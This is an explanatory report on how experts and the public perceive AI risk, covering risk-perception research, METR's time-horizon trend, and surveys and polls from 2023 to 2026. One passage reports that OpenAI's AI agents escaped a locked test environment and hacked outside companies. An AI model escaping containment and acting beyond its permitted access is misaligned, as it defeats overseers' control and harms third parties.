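# Public and expert awareness of AI risk, and why people plan late for rapid technological change

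## What awareness, concern, salience and preparation mean

Research on public awareness of artificial intelligence (AI) risk looks at what people outside the field know about the harms that specialists expect from AI, how much they worry about those harms, and whether they change any plans as a result. It draws on the study of risk perception, which psychologists began in the 1970s with hazards such as nuclear power and pesticides. Specialists often see a fast change coming well before it alters what other people study, save for, buy or vote on. This happened with COVID-19 in the first weeks of 2020, and it may be happening with AI.

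As of late 2026, most Americans say that AI worries them. This weakens the simplest explanation for why people plan late, that nobody has told them about the risk, and it means that "public awareness" needs to be split into more precise terms. *Awareness* here means having heard of a risk and being able to say roughly what it is. *Concern* means telling a pollster that the risk is worrying. *Salience* is how readily an issue comes to mind and how highly it ranks among the things a person cares about. Someone can sincerely tell a pollster that AI is dangerous and otherwise rarely think about it. *Preparation* is a step that someone takes because they expect a change, and that requires substantial money or effort or is hard to reverse, such as retraining, saving or stockpiling.

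### From a warning to a decision

Suppose a student is about to accept a place on a three-year computer science degree in the summer of 2026. For a warning about AI to change her mind, she has to hear it, believe it, expect the change soon, think it applies to her, rank it above her other worries, have something useful to do about it, and do it.

Someone who has used chatbots at school will find it easier to hear a warning about AI than to believe it. Pollsters measure awareness by asking people how much they have heard or read. Whether she believes the warning depends partly on who she thinks is giving it and why, which pollsters study by asking about concern and trust. It may also depend on how earlier warnings turned out, and forecasting records help show whether her doubt is reasonable.

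Timing is a separate matter. She may accept that AI will one day write most software but expect that to happen long after she graduates in 2029. A person's *timeline* is the date by which they expect AI to reach a stated ability. Researchers can compare timelines by asking specialists and everyone else the same question, and experiments on how people predict the growth of a quantity can suggest why the dates differ.

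Even if she expects the change soon, she may think that it will hit mediocre programmers and that she won't be one. It therefore helps when pollsters ask about people's own jobs separately from jobs in general. She also has tuition fees, rent and her parents' opinion to think about. To find out how much attention AI gets alongside such concerns, pollsters have to ask people to rank issues or to name the most important problem without a prompt, because a question about AI alone puts the subject in their minds.

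If AI is still her biggest worry, she has to decide what to study instead. A system that can do a programmer's work may soon do an accountant's, and the specialists who warn about AI have no agreed advice on degrees. She may well enrol as planned, just like a student who never heard the warning. Enrolment figures, savings, hiring and share prices record what people did, so they are the best evidence on the last step, preparation, but on their own they cannot show at which step someone stopped. Official inquiries into past disasters sometimes can, at least for governments, because investigators read the memos and question the people who wrote them.

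Modest losses at each of the seven steps can leave a population mostly worried and mostly unprepared, even if nobody is especially foolish. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of people get past each step. The share who end up acting is then 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21%. If a publicity campaign ensured that everybody heard the warning, and the newcomers behaved like the rest at the other six steps, that share would rise to only 26%. Real people do not take the steps in strict order, and some students will switch courses because a parent insists, without believing any of the warning. Stopping partway can also be sensible, because changing course is expensive and a student who waits a year will know more.

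### What AI specialists have warned of

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (May 30, 2023) announced the best-known warning, a one-sentence statement in which leading researchers and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement didn't say when the risk might arise or how to reduce it.

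In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, went further and circulated a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until there was strong public support for the work and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. More than 50,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the call, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians of left and right. The signatories were a far broader group than in 2023, so the call was less purely a statement by specialists.

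The warnings of 2026 were more concrete. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes three. On April 7 the AI company Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. On June 4 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing development and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

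"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies, appeared a week later. More than 1,200 employees, including senior executives, signed it within a day or so, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but did not yet ask it to slow development.

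The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the wording for that restraint because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger is or whether it is time to act. He also reproduced a clause-by-clause attack by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. Soares objected that specialists disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2–20% or above 90%, and that the authorities would close a bridge at once if its engineers disagreed over the same odds of collapse. Vague wording attracts signatures, but it also leaves readers unsure how alarmed to be. The letter contains nothing about whether our student, reading it in July, should get a degree in computer science.

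### How fast the technology has moved

She would get a better sense of the pace from the *time horizon*, a measurement that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has published since March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to carry out self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It gives the same tasks to an AI agent, six attempts each, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In simplified form the curve is

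p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the AI works, which is usually several times less. Models also do not succeed evenly across tasks of a given length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do any job with an eight-hour day, because METR compares the people it times to new hires who know nothing about the project, and its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring,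 which most office work lacks.

The measurement became famous for its trend. METR's first paper on it, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, at about 50 minutes, and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reports that the *doubling time*, the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double, had shortened to about 3.6 months. The two horizons come from different sets of tasks, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the growth. METR needed new tasks because, as it had warned in May 2026, its existing ones could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

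*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend to account for uncertainty in the human task times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between professionals would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if the stronger professionals took on the harder tasks, which the reanalysis did not test. The speed of the trend is therefore better established than the exact figure for any model, but neither shows how long the trend will last.

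Speed matters most to the student, whose degree lasts 36 months. If horizons double every seven months, the rate METR reported in 2025, they would grow about 35-fold while she studies. If they double every 3.6 months, they would double ten times and grow about a thousandfold. Neither is a forecast, but a plan that suits the slower rate might not suit the faster one, and the estimate changed in under two years. ErnestScribbler, posting on a web forum where AI safety researchers gather, assumes that all readers have seen METR's chart, but probably few people choosing a degree have.

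### Missing knowledge or different questions

Critics use the term *deficit model* for the belief that the public disagrees with specialists because it lacks facts, and will agree once it has them. This attitude existed before the term did. Many people associate it with a 1985 report on public understanding of science by a Royal Society committee under the geneticist Walter Bodmer, but Nerlich (2017) reviewed the early texts and found no denigration of the public in that report. A 1988 article by Robin Millar and Brian Wynne was among the earliest discussions of the deficit model she found.

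Missing knowledge explains some gaps between expert and public concern. In 1987, specialists at the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas, at or near the top of 31 environmental problems, while the public ranked it at or near the bottom in polls. Radon has no smell or colour, and people who have never heard of it cannot fear it. But missing knowledge doesn't explain well why the public ranked hazardous waste sites first. People were probably more concerned about these sites because they have owners who can be held responsible, and because the neighbours never agreed to live beside them.

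The psychologist Paul Slovic showed how to measure differences of this kind. *Perception of Risk* (1987) reviews a decade of studies in which people rated hazards on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary, how well scientists understand the danger, and how much dread it arouses. In one comparison, members of the League of Women Voters, college students, members of a business club and a small group of professional risk assessors each ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power first, while the professionals ranked it twentieth. The professionals' rankings closely matched yearly deaths, whereas lay rankings followed other factors even when lay people had a fair idea of the death toll.

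Statistical analysis of a longer list of hazards grouped most of the qualities into two factors. *Dread risk* combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair split of risks and benefits. *Unknown risk* covers hazards that are new, unobservable, poorly understood and slow to show harm. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more lay people wanted government to reduce it. Slovic accepted that the public gets some facts wrong, but argued that its idea of risk goes beyond counting deaths to include legitimate concerns that specialists leave out.

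The sociologist Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) examined sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after rain had brought down radioactive caesium from the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Officials first played down any effect, then banned the sale of sheep from the affected fells for three weeks, and later extended the ban indefinitely. They had based their prediction on how caesium behaves in clay soils, but the fells are acid peat. The farmers also lived near the Sellafield nuclear plant and remembered official reassurances about a serious fire there in 1957. They lacked a reason to rely on the people supplying information more than they lacked the information itself. Wynne concluded that trust and credibility determine whether people take up scientific advice, and that both depend on social relationships and identities.

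Critics of the deficit model have sometimes distrusted surveys altogether because early surveys of public knowledge resembled school quizzes. Bauer and colleagues (2007) thought this was a mistake, because the criticism applied to an assumption that specialists made about the public, and the survey method does not require that assumption. Wynne (2008) complained that several well-known readings had misunderstood his critique, and he asked whether the dispute was over knowledge or over people's concerns and meanings.

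For AI, each tradition fits a different part of the student's path. Timing looks most like a knowledge problem, because a person either knows METR's doubling time or doesn't. Belief looks more like the Cumbrian case. Slovic's findings also suggest that concern should be the least surprising response to AI, since specialists describe it as new, possibly catastrophic and hard to control. But his subjects were rating hazards on a list in front of them, and he did not measure how often they thought about nuclear power in daily life or whether they had acted on their concern, for example by moving house.

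### Who counts as an expert

In this report, an *expert* is someone who works on the technology or hazard in question. Everyone else is a *non-specialist*, including most officials, managers and investors. This distinction is awkward to defend for AI because so many of the experts work for companies that sell it.

"Pacing the Frontier" shows how hard it is to judge concern from signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed. A slowdown would cost many of the signers money, and warnings against one's own interest usually deserve some extra weight, though a sceptic can say that talk of dangerous power is good advertising, or that slower development would suit the companies already in front. Andrew Trask compared the signatures with LinkedIn staff counts, in a tally that Mowshowitz reprinted, and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had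 signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are not a reliable measure of concern either, because staff who did not sign may disagree, be busy or do a job that has nothing to do with research.

Independent specialists would be the obvious remedy, but they depend on the companies for access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say where Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. That may well be true, but readers, like the Cumbrian farmers, still have to take experts' conclusions largely on trust.

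Expertise is also specific to a subject. An engineer who trains AI models knows a good deal about what next year's model will do, but may know very little about how quickly banks and hospitals will rearrange their work around it. A labour economist might be a better guide for the student deciding on her degree. By the definition above, an economist who studies AI's effect on jobs is an expert on that effect, even without being able to build a model. Some researchers survey academics, while others survey company employees or practised forecasters, and newspapers may call any of these groups "experts" in a headline.

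## Surveys that put the same questions to AI experts and the public

Since 2023, at least four research teams have asked AI experts and the public the same or nearly the same questions, and each team found its experts in a different place. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, invited people who had written papers for or given talks at 21 AI conferences, some of which covered business, policy or ethics rather than engineering. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report the results in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Philipp Brauner of RWTH Aachen University and his colleagues surveyed academics who study AI, mostly in Germany and the Netherlands, and published their study in the journal *AI & Society*. Petrova (2026) describes it in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*. For *What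 are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) wrote to people who had posted AI papers on a large online archive. Anthropic polled its own employees, and Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared their answers with a national poll in *The AI expectations gap*.

| Study | Public | Experts | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | Random sample of 5,410 US adults | 1,013 conference authors and presenters living in the US | August–October 2024 |
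| Brauner and colleagues, in Petrova | 1,110 people in Germany | 119 academics | Early 2023 |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | British polls by other organisations, 2023 | 4,260 authors of AI papers, in 92 countries | June–July 2024 |
| Sacher and colleagues | 10,980 US adults from an online panel | 1,334 Anthropic employees, from every department | August 2026 |

Pew has the best sample of the public. It recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, which gives it a *probability sample*, meaning that nearly every US adult had a chance of selection. Experts can't be sampled this way because no complete list of them exists, so the expert figures describe only those who replied. O’Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors and report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed answers from about 4% of those they invited. Their comparison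 with the public is also the least closely matched of the four, since they took questions from British polls of the year before and put them to researchers all over the world. They checked whether researchers in Britain answered differently and found no substantial differences.

### Worry, hope and the weight of each

In 2024, AI experts in the United States were much more positive about AI than the American public. When Pew asked how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, 51% of the public said they were more concerned than excited, compared with 15% of the experts. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, and 76% thought it was more likely to benefit than harm them personally. Among the public, the figures were 17% and 24%. Both groups may well be right about how AI will affect them personally, because people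 who publish on AI tend to earn their living from it.

The public and AI experts gave similar answers about most specific harms. McClain and colleagues found that 66% of the public and 70% of the experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. Majorities of both groups feared that the government would regulate AI too little rather than too much. The researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed most often picked the same three harms as the British public did: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The two groups disagreed much more about benefits. In the British poll, 36% of people did not think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers.

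Experts also seem to give benefits more weight. Each participant in Brauner's study rated a random selection from 71 statements about what AI might do in the next ten years, from tutoring students to destroying humanity. They judged how likely each was, how risky, how useful, and how good or bad overall. The researchers could then estimate how strongly risk and usefulness each fed into the overall verdict. In simplified form,

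verdict = b × benefit − r × risk

and among the experts b was about three times r. An expert who came to think a system one point riskier would need only a third of a point of extra benefit to like it as much as before. Members of the public would need more, because risk pulled their verdicts down much harder, according to Petrova. Two people could therefore accept identical facts about a self-driving car and still disagree about whether to welcome it. The expert group was small and people were reacting to imaginary scenarios in passing, so the ratio is rough. It still counts against the deficit model.

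Experts also see risks in AI. In a separate study, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, Bao and colleagues grouped 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how much risk and benefit they perceived. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, roughly twice the share among the public.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, and sorted 3,718 answers into about 50 categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, ahead of misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, which was fewer than named hype (5.1%) or the public's poor understanding of AI (5.4%). O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to AI safety specialists' attention to long-term, speculative dangers, and conclude that most researchers regard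 AI as a normal technology.

The question doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Asking people for their greatest worry elicits what comes to mind first, so it measures something closer to salience than to concern. A researcher who thinks that AI fraud is certain and that extinction is 5% likely could reasonably write "fraud". The category was also narrow. Another 4% of answers were about alignment and control, the problem of keeping AI systems working toward human purposes, which many people who warn of extinction consider its most likely cause. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers instead asked for the probability of human extinction. O’Donovan and colleagues object to this method because they think it hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. Both methods influence the answers somewhat, since asking about extinction makes people think of it, and asking for a single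 worry leaves out their other concerns.

In Pew's survey, 64% of the public but only 39% of the experts thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. The gap was smaller when Pew asked about particular occupations. About three-quarters of both groups expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and about half or more of both expected fewer for software engineers. Truck driving was the big exception, with 62% of experts but only 33% of the public expecting fewer jobs, perhaps because more of the experts had self-driving vehicles in mind.

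### The same present and a different 2030

Pew's 20-year span is too long to show whether experts expect change sooner than the public does. The most useful evidence on that question comes from Anthropic's economists, who asked about particular years. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the full report, describes the method. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed the public from August 11 to 23, 2026, through an opt-in online panel. The economists weighted the answers to match the US adult population by age, sex, race, education, region and income. Anthropic ran its internal poll from August 9 to 12 and did not weight the answers.

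Both groups said when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The question was whether AI would be technically able to do the task, not whether employers would choose to use it. The two groups largely agreed on what AI can do now but differed widely in their expectations for 2030. The unemployment forecasts below come from IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

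| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of their own work that they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| Say a task now takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
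| US unemployment that most of them expect in 2030 | About 8% or lower (workers) | Above 12% |
| US economic growth in 2030 that their answers imply (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The Nobel question gives the cleanest comparison because everyone was judging the same feat. Answers about one's own work depend on the job, so a roofer and a programmer with identical timelines for AI could still give very different figures. IT之家 reports that mechanics and workers in production and transport expected AI to take on the smallest share of their jobs, while people in technology, business and finance expected more. Some of the gap between 28% and 75% therefore reflects differences in people's jobs, not in their beliefs about AI.

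The 39% also comes from only half of the public sample, though that is still thousands of people. The other half answered questions about 2027 instead of 2030. More importantly, the analysis left out people who chose "don't know", who made up between 12% and 21% of the public, depending on the question. If they are included, between 31% and 34% of the people who saw the Nobel question said yes. Staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question.

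A third of adults expect a machine to do Nobel-level science within about four years, which is still a large share, and it seems to be growing. When Morning Consult put the same questions to 7,613 adults in late September, the share had risen from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any item. The economic growth implied by the typical respondent's answers rose only from 5.4% to 5.6%.

Sacher and colleagues calculated those growth rates by feeding each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. The answers covered AI's abilities, how widely employers would adopt it, how independently it would work, how much time it would save and how quickly displaced workers would find new jobs. The US economy grew by 2.2% in 2025. At that rate it would double in about 32 years, compared with 13 years at 5.4% and about four and a half at 17.1%. Zhou (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, points out that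 the last of these has no precedent. Nobody forecast growth directly, so 5.4% is what the typical American's separate answers add up to in this model, not necessarily the growth they expect. The public's answers imply far less change than those of Anthropic's staff, but much more than the recent past would suggest.

### Where the two groups part

Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was very similar among workers and staff. Staff apparently expect higher unemployment because they start from a different belief about AI, rather than a different theory of how automation affects employment.

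Zhou overstates the similarity in calling the two groups' reasoning completely identical. A gloomy person may give high answers to both questions without connecting them, and two groups can have the same slope but expect different levels of unemployment for a given amount of automation. Still, Zhou's reading fits the figures in the table. If it is right, a campaign to explain that automation could cause unemployment would tell most people something they already believe. They are more likely to doubt that AI will be able to do their work by 2030.

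The difference over time savings complicates this account because it concerns the present. Both groups had similar opinions of what AI can do now, yet staff were more than twice as likely to say that it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less. According to Park, a breakdown in the report's appendix shows that beliefs about time saved account for the largest part of the gap in implied growth. Pew found a similar difference two years earlier, when 61% of experts who had used a chatbot called it extremely or very helpful, compared with 33% of users among the public. People can evidently agree that AI can write a contract or a program while disagreeing about how much it helps them in their everyday work, and their own experience probably affects what they expect next.

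The student choosing a degree may already accept that AI threatens jobs. These findings suggest that her plan probably depends more on how soon she expects the change and whether she thinks it will affect her. Her plan looks reasonable if she expects AI to do a quarter of a programmer's work by the time she graduates, but much riskier if she expects it to do three-quarters.

### One company's staff as experts

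Anthropic's economists polled the company's staff because they build and use the most advanced AI every day. IT之家 reports that Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist and a co-author of the study, says Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in applying AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents were working six hours in interactive sessions for every hour an employee worked. Staff also have larger budgets for AI tools than most workers and often try models before release. Some of their confidence may come from this greater exposure to AI.

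But an 18-month head start cannot explain the whole gap. If the rest of the economy followed Anthropic's path 18 months behind, it would be roughly where Anthropic is in mid-2029 by late 2030, and the average worker should expect AI to be capable of well over 28% of the work. Either most jobs suit AI less well than Anthropic's do, the public is underestimating AI's progress, or Anthropic's staff are overestimating it.

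The Anthropic employees' answers may not represent the views of AI specialists in general. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and those who stop believing it can leave, so its employees would probably be more bullish than other specialists even if they learned nothing at work. Many presumably also own shares in the company, which Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes as a $1 trillion public company, and so have a financial reason to hope that its product works. The poll also covered every department, so some of the 1,334 employees polled were presumably recruiters, lawyers or accountants who don't work on the technology itself.

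Anthropic staff are also better placed to answer some questions than others. Experience with an unreleased model is relevant to forecasting scientific discovery by 2030, but helps much less in predicting whether American unemployment, which stood at 4.2%, will pass 12%. According to the report, staff answers are neither the company's plans nor its official forecasts. Putting the same questions to AI academics, or to software engineers at companies that do not sell AI, would help show how much of the gap comes from technical knowledge and how much from working at Anthropic.

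### How far the pattern holds

Together, the surveys suggest that the public is more worried than experts but expects less change, and expects it later. Each of these patterns has exceptions.

Brauner's experts rated the 71 developments as more likely, on average, than the public did. But the public gave higher ratings to the catastrophic ones, such as a total loss of human control, which the experts thought highly unlikely. In Pew's survey, the public likewise expected more job losses than the experts did. These results suggest that the public expects AI to have fewer useful abilities than experts do, but to cause more harm. Slovic's work on dread would have predicted the public's greater expectation of harm.

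The evidence that the public expects AI to reach given abilities later than experts do comes mainly from Anthropic's survey. Pew and O'Donovan's team published nothing comparable on timing, and Brauner asked only about the next ten years. Other experts disagree widely about dates, and a group that expected slower progress than Anthropic's staff might have given dates much closer to the public's.

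Whether experts are less worried than the public depends a good deal on which experts answer. Pew's conference authors were less pessimistic than the public about jobs in 2024, while Anthropic's staff were more pessimistic than the public about unemployment in 2026. Two years of AI progress and differences in wording may explain some of that reversal. Pew's experts also differed widely among themselves. Only 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, against 63% of the men, so the women were closer to the public (17%) than to the men. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 59% of the public and 39% of experts in business.

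Some specialists are more alarmed than any of these. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, the average was 21.5%. A million deaths or $100 billion of financial loss was enough to count as a catastrophe, so the term covered events far short of extinction. People who volunteer for three rounds of questions about AI risk are likely to be worried already, and because the study had no public sample, it cannot show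 that the panel was more worried than ordinary people.

The best-supported difference between experts and the public is in what they think AI will be able to do. The academics in Brauner's survey and Anthropic's employees both expected AI to do more than the public did, even though one group was relaxed about catastrophe and the other foresaw mass unemployment.

### How safe is safe enough

Brauner's weights imply that experts and the public could disagree about AI even if they agreed on the odds. An Australian survey asked how much risk from AI people would accept. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% of 933 Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel writes that expert assessments put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher, equivalent to five Dreamliner airliners crashing every day.

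People can tell a pollster that AI should be as safe as flying without giving anything up, and few would ask for less. Some of the team's other questions involved trade-offs, so the answers are more informative, though still hypothetical. Four in five respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

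Noetel gives the inputs to the "4,000 times" figure but not the arithmetic, which can be reconstructed. Commercial flying kills about 150 people a year. Four thousand times that is 600,000 deaths a year, or about 1,640 a day, which would indeed fill five Dreamliners. AI is not killing people at that rate, so the figure must be an average over possible futures. It seems to come from forecasters with good records in prediction tournaments, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%.

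Suppose the calculation uses the lower figure of 2% and spreads the deaths over 75 years. At 600,000 a year, that makes 45 million *expected deaths*, meaning the number of people a catastrophe would kill multiplied by the chance of its happening. A 2% chance yields 45 million only if the catastrophe kills 2.25 billion people on average, more than a quarter of humanity. AI would be about 1,400 times as deadly as aviation if the catastrophe killed a tenth of the world's 8 billion people, and about 14,000 times as deadly if it killed everyone. If one catastrophe in five killed everyone and the rest killed a tenth, the multiple would be almost exactly 4,000. With the 12% estimate, the same mixture gives about 24,000, in the region of the 30,000 that Noetel attributes to AI experts. He may have used another method, but any method has to assume how many people a catastrophe would kill, and the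 multiple is very sensitive to that assumption.

The comparison also puts a known number, last year's deaths in air crashes, beside a guess, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk of another. The image of daily crashes also misleadingly suggests that Australians face a steady toll now, when the risk could be tiny for years and then large. The 600,000 deaths are spread over the whole world, and Australia's share by population would be about 2,000 a year, or enough people to fill six Dreamliners.

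Yet the main point holds even if the estimates are far too high. If the forecasters' lower estimate were a hundred times too high, and a catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, AI would still be about 14 times as deadly as flying. The true risk would have to be more than ten times lower still for AI to meet the standard that 94% of the respondents say they expect.

Noetel's team surveyed only the public, so its results cannot show that experts would accept less safety. The team compared the risk that people said they would tolerate with the risk that forecasters estimate. Of the respondents, 74% also worried that the government would regulate AI too little, and only 23% trusted technology companies to make it safe.

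## Polls on how important AI is to people

Someone who wants AI to be as safe as flying may still go months without thinking about it. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told one pollster they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In the same month, about 1% told another that advancing technology was the country's most important problem. Both figures are probably accurate, since the first pollster asked about AI and the second left people to name a problem themselves.

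### When the pollster brings up AI

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten" human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Because the question asked only about a potential threat, someone who puts the odds of extinction at 1% could truthfully answer "somewhat concerned", and so could someone who has never considered the odds. The poll found more support for precautions, with 86% wanting AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 77% wanting them either to slow down or to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems.

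Other pollsters who ask about AI directly also find a worried public. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a late September poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In that poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with different wordings and found more people negative than positive about AI in every one. In Pew's survey of June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Pew first asked, in 2021, about twice as many people were mainly concerned as were mainly excited.

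All five surveys used probability samples. Roser left out polls of volunteers who sign up online, which can be badly wrong. In one that Roser cites, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question. Volunteer panels can still be useful for tracking change if the pollster keeps the method the same, because a constant error cancels out when one result is subtracted from another.

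Wording affects poll results even when the sample is random. Pew lets people say that they are equally concerned and excited, and 37% did so in June. Without that option, many would have had to choose a side. The effect can be large even within one firm's surveys. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a set of slides from a firm that tests political messages for Democrats, includes two similar questions from early 2026. On AI's long-term impact on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. On the future development of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. Some people may expect the technology to go well and society to go badly. But 29% also answered "not sure" to the first question, which left fewer to call themselves optimists.

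Mentioning AI can itself add to the worry. In a March 2026 Blue Rose Research poll, 56% of people were concerned that someone in their family would lose a job to AI within a year, while 52% were concerned that someone in their family would lose a job for any reason in that time. Job loss for any reason includes job loss to AI, so it must be at least as likely. The gap is only four points, but it is in the direction one would expect if a vivid cause makes an outcome seem more worrying.

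### When people have to think of AI themselves

A *closed question* names a subject or supplies a list of answers. An *open question* lets people reply in their own words and is better for measuring salience. The best-known open question is from Gallup, an American polling company that telephones a random sample of adults every month and asks what they think is the most important problem facing the country. Gallup's closest category to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". The percentages below come from Gallup (2026) for January to July and from Gallup's *Most Important Problem* for August and September.

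| 2026 | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers/technology | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | 1 | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Unemployment/jobs | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Healthcare | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Cost of living/inflation | 11 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 13 |
| Government/poor leadership | 32 | 29 | 28 | 28 | 26 | 26 | 28 | 25 | 30 |

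Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults in July, so a figure under 0.5% means that, ignoring weighting, fewer than six of them named computers or technology. In a sample of that size, 1% means between six and 17 people. Many people named more than one problem (each month's answers add up to at least 133%), so AI could appear in the table without being anyone's greatest worry.

Other open-ended questions have produced similar results. In July 2026, Pew asked registered voters which one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress discuss. Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) lists every answer that reached 4%, and AI is not among them. The economy, including the cost of living and taxes, was at 29%, followed by government ethics and reform at 9% and immigration at 7%.

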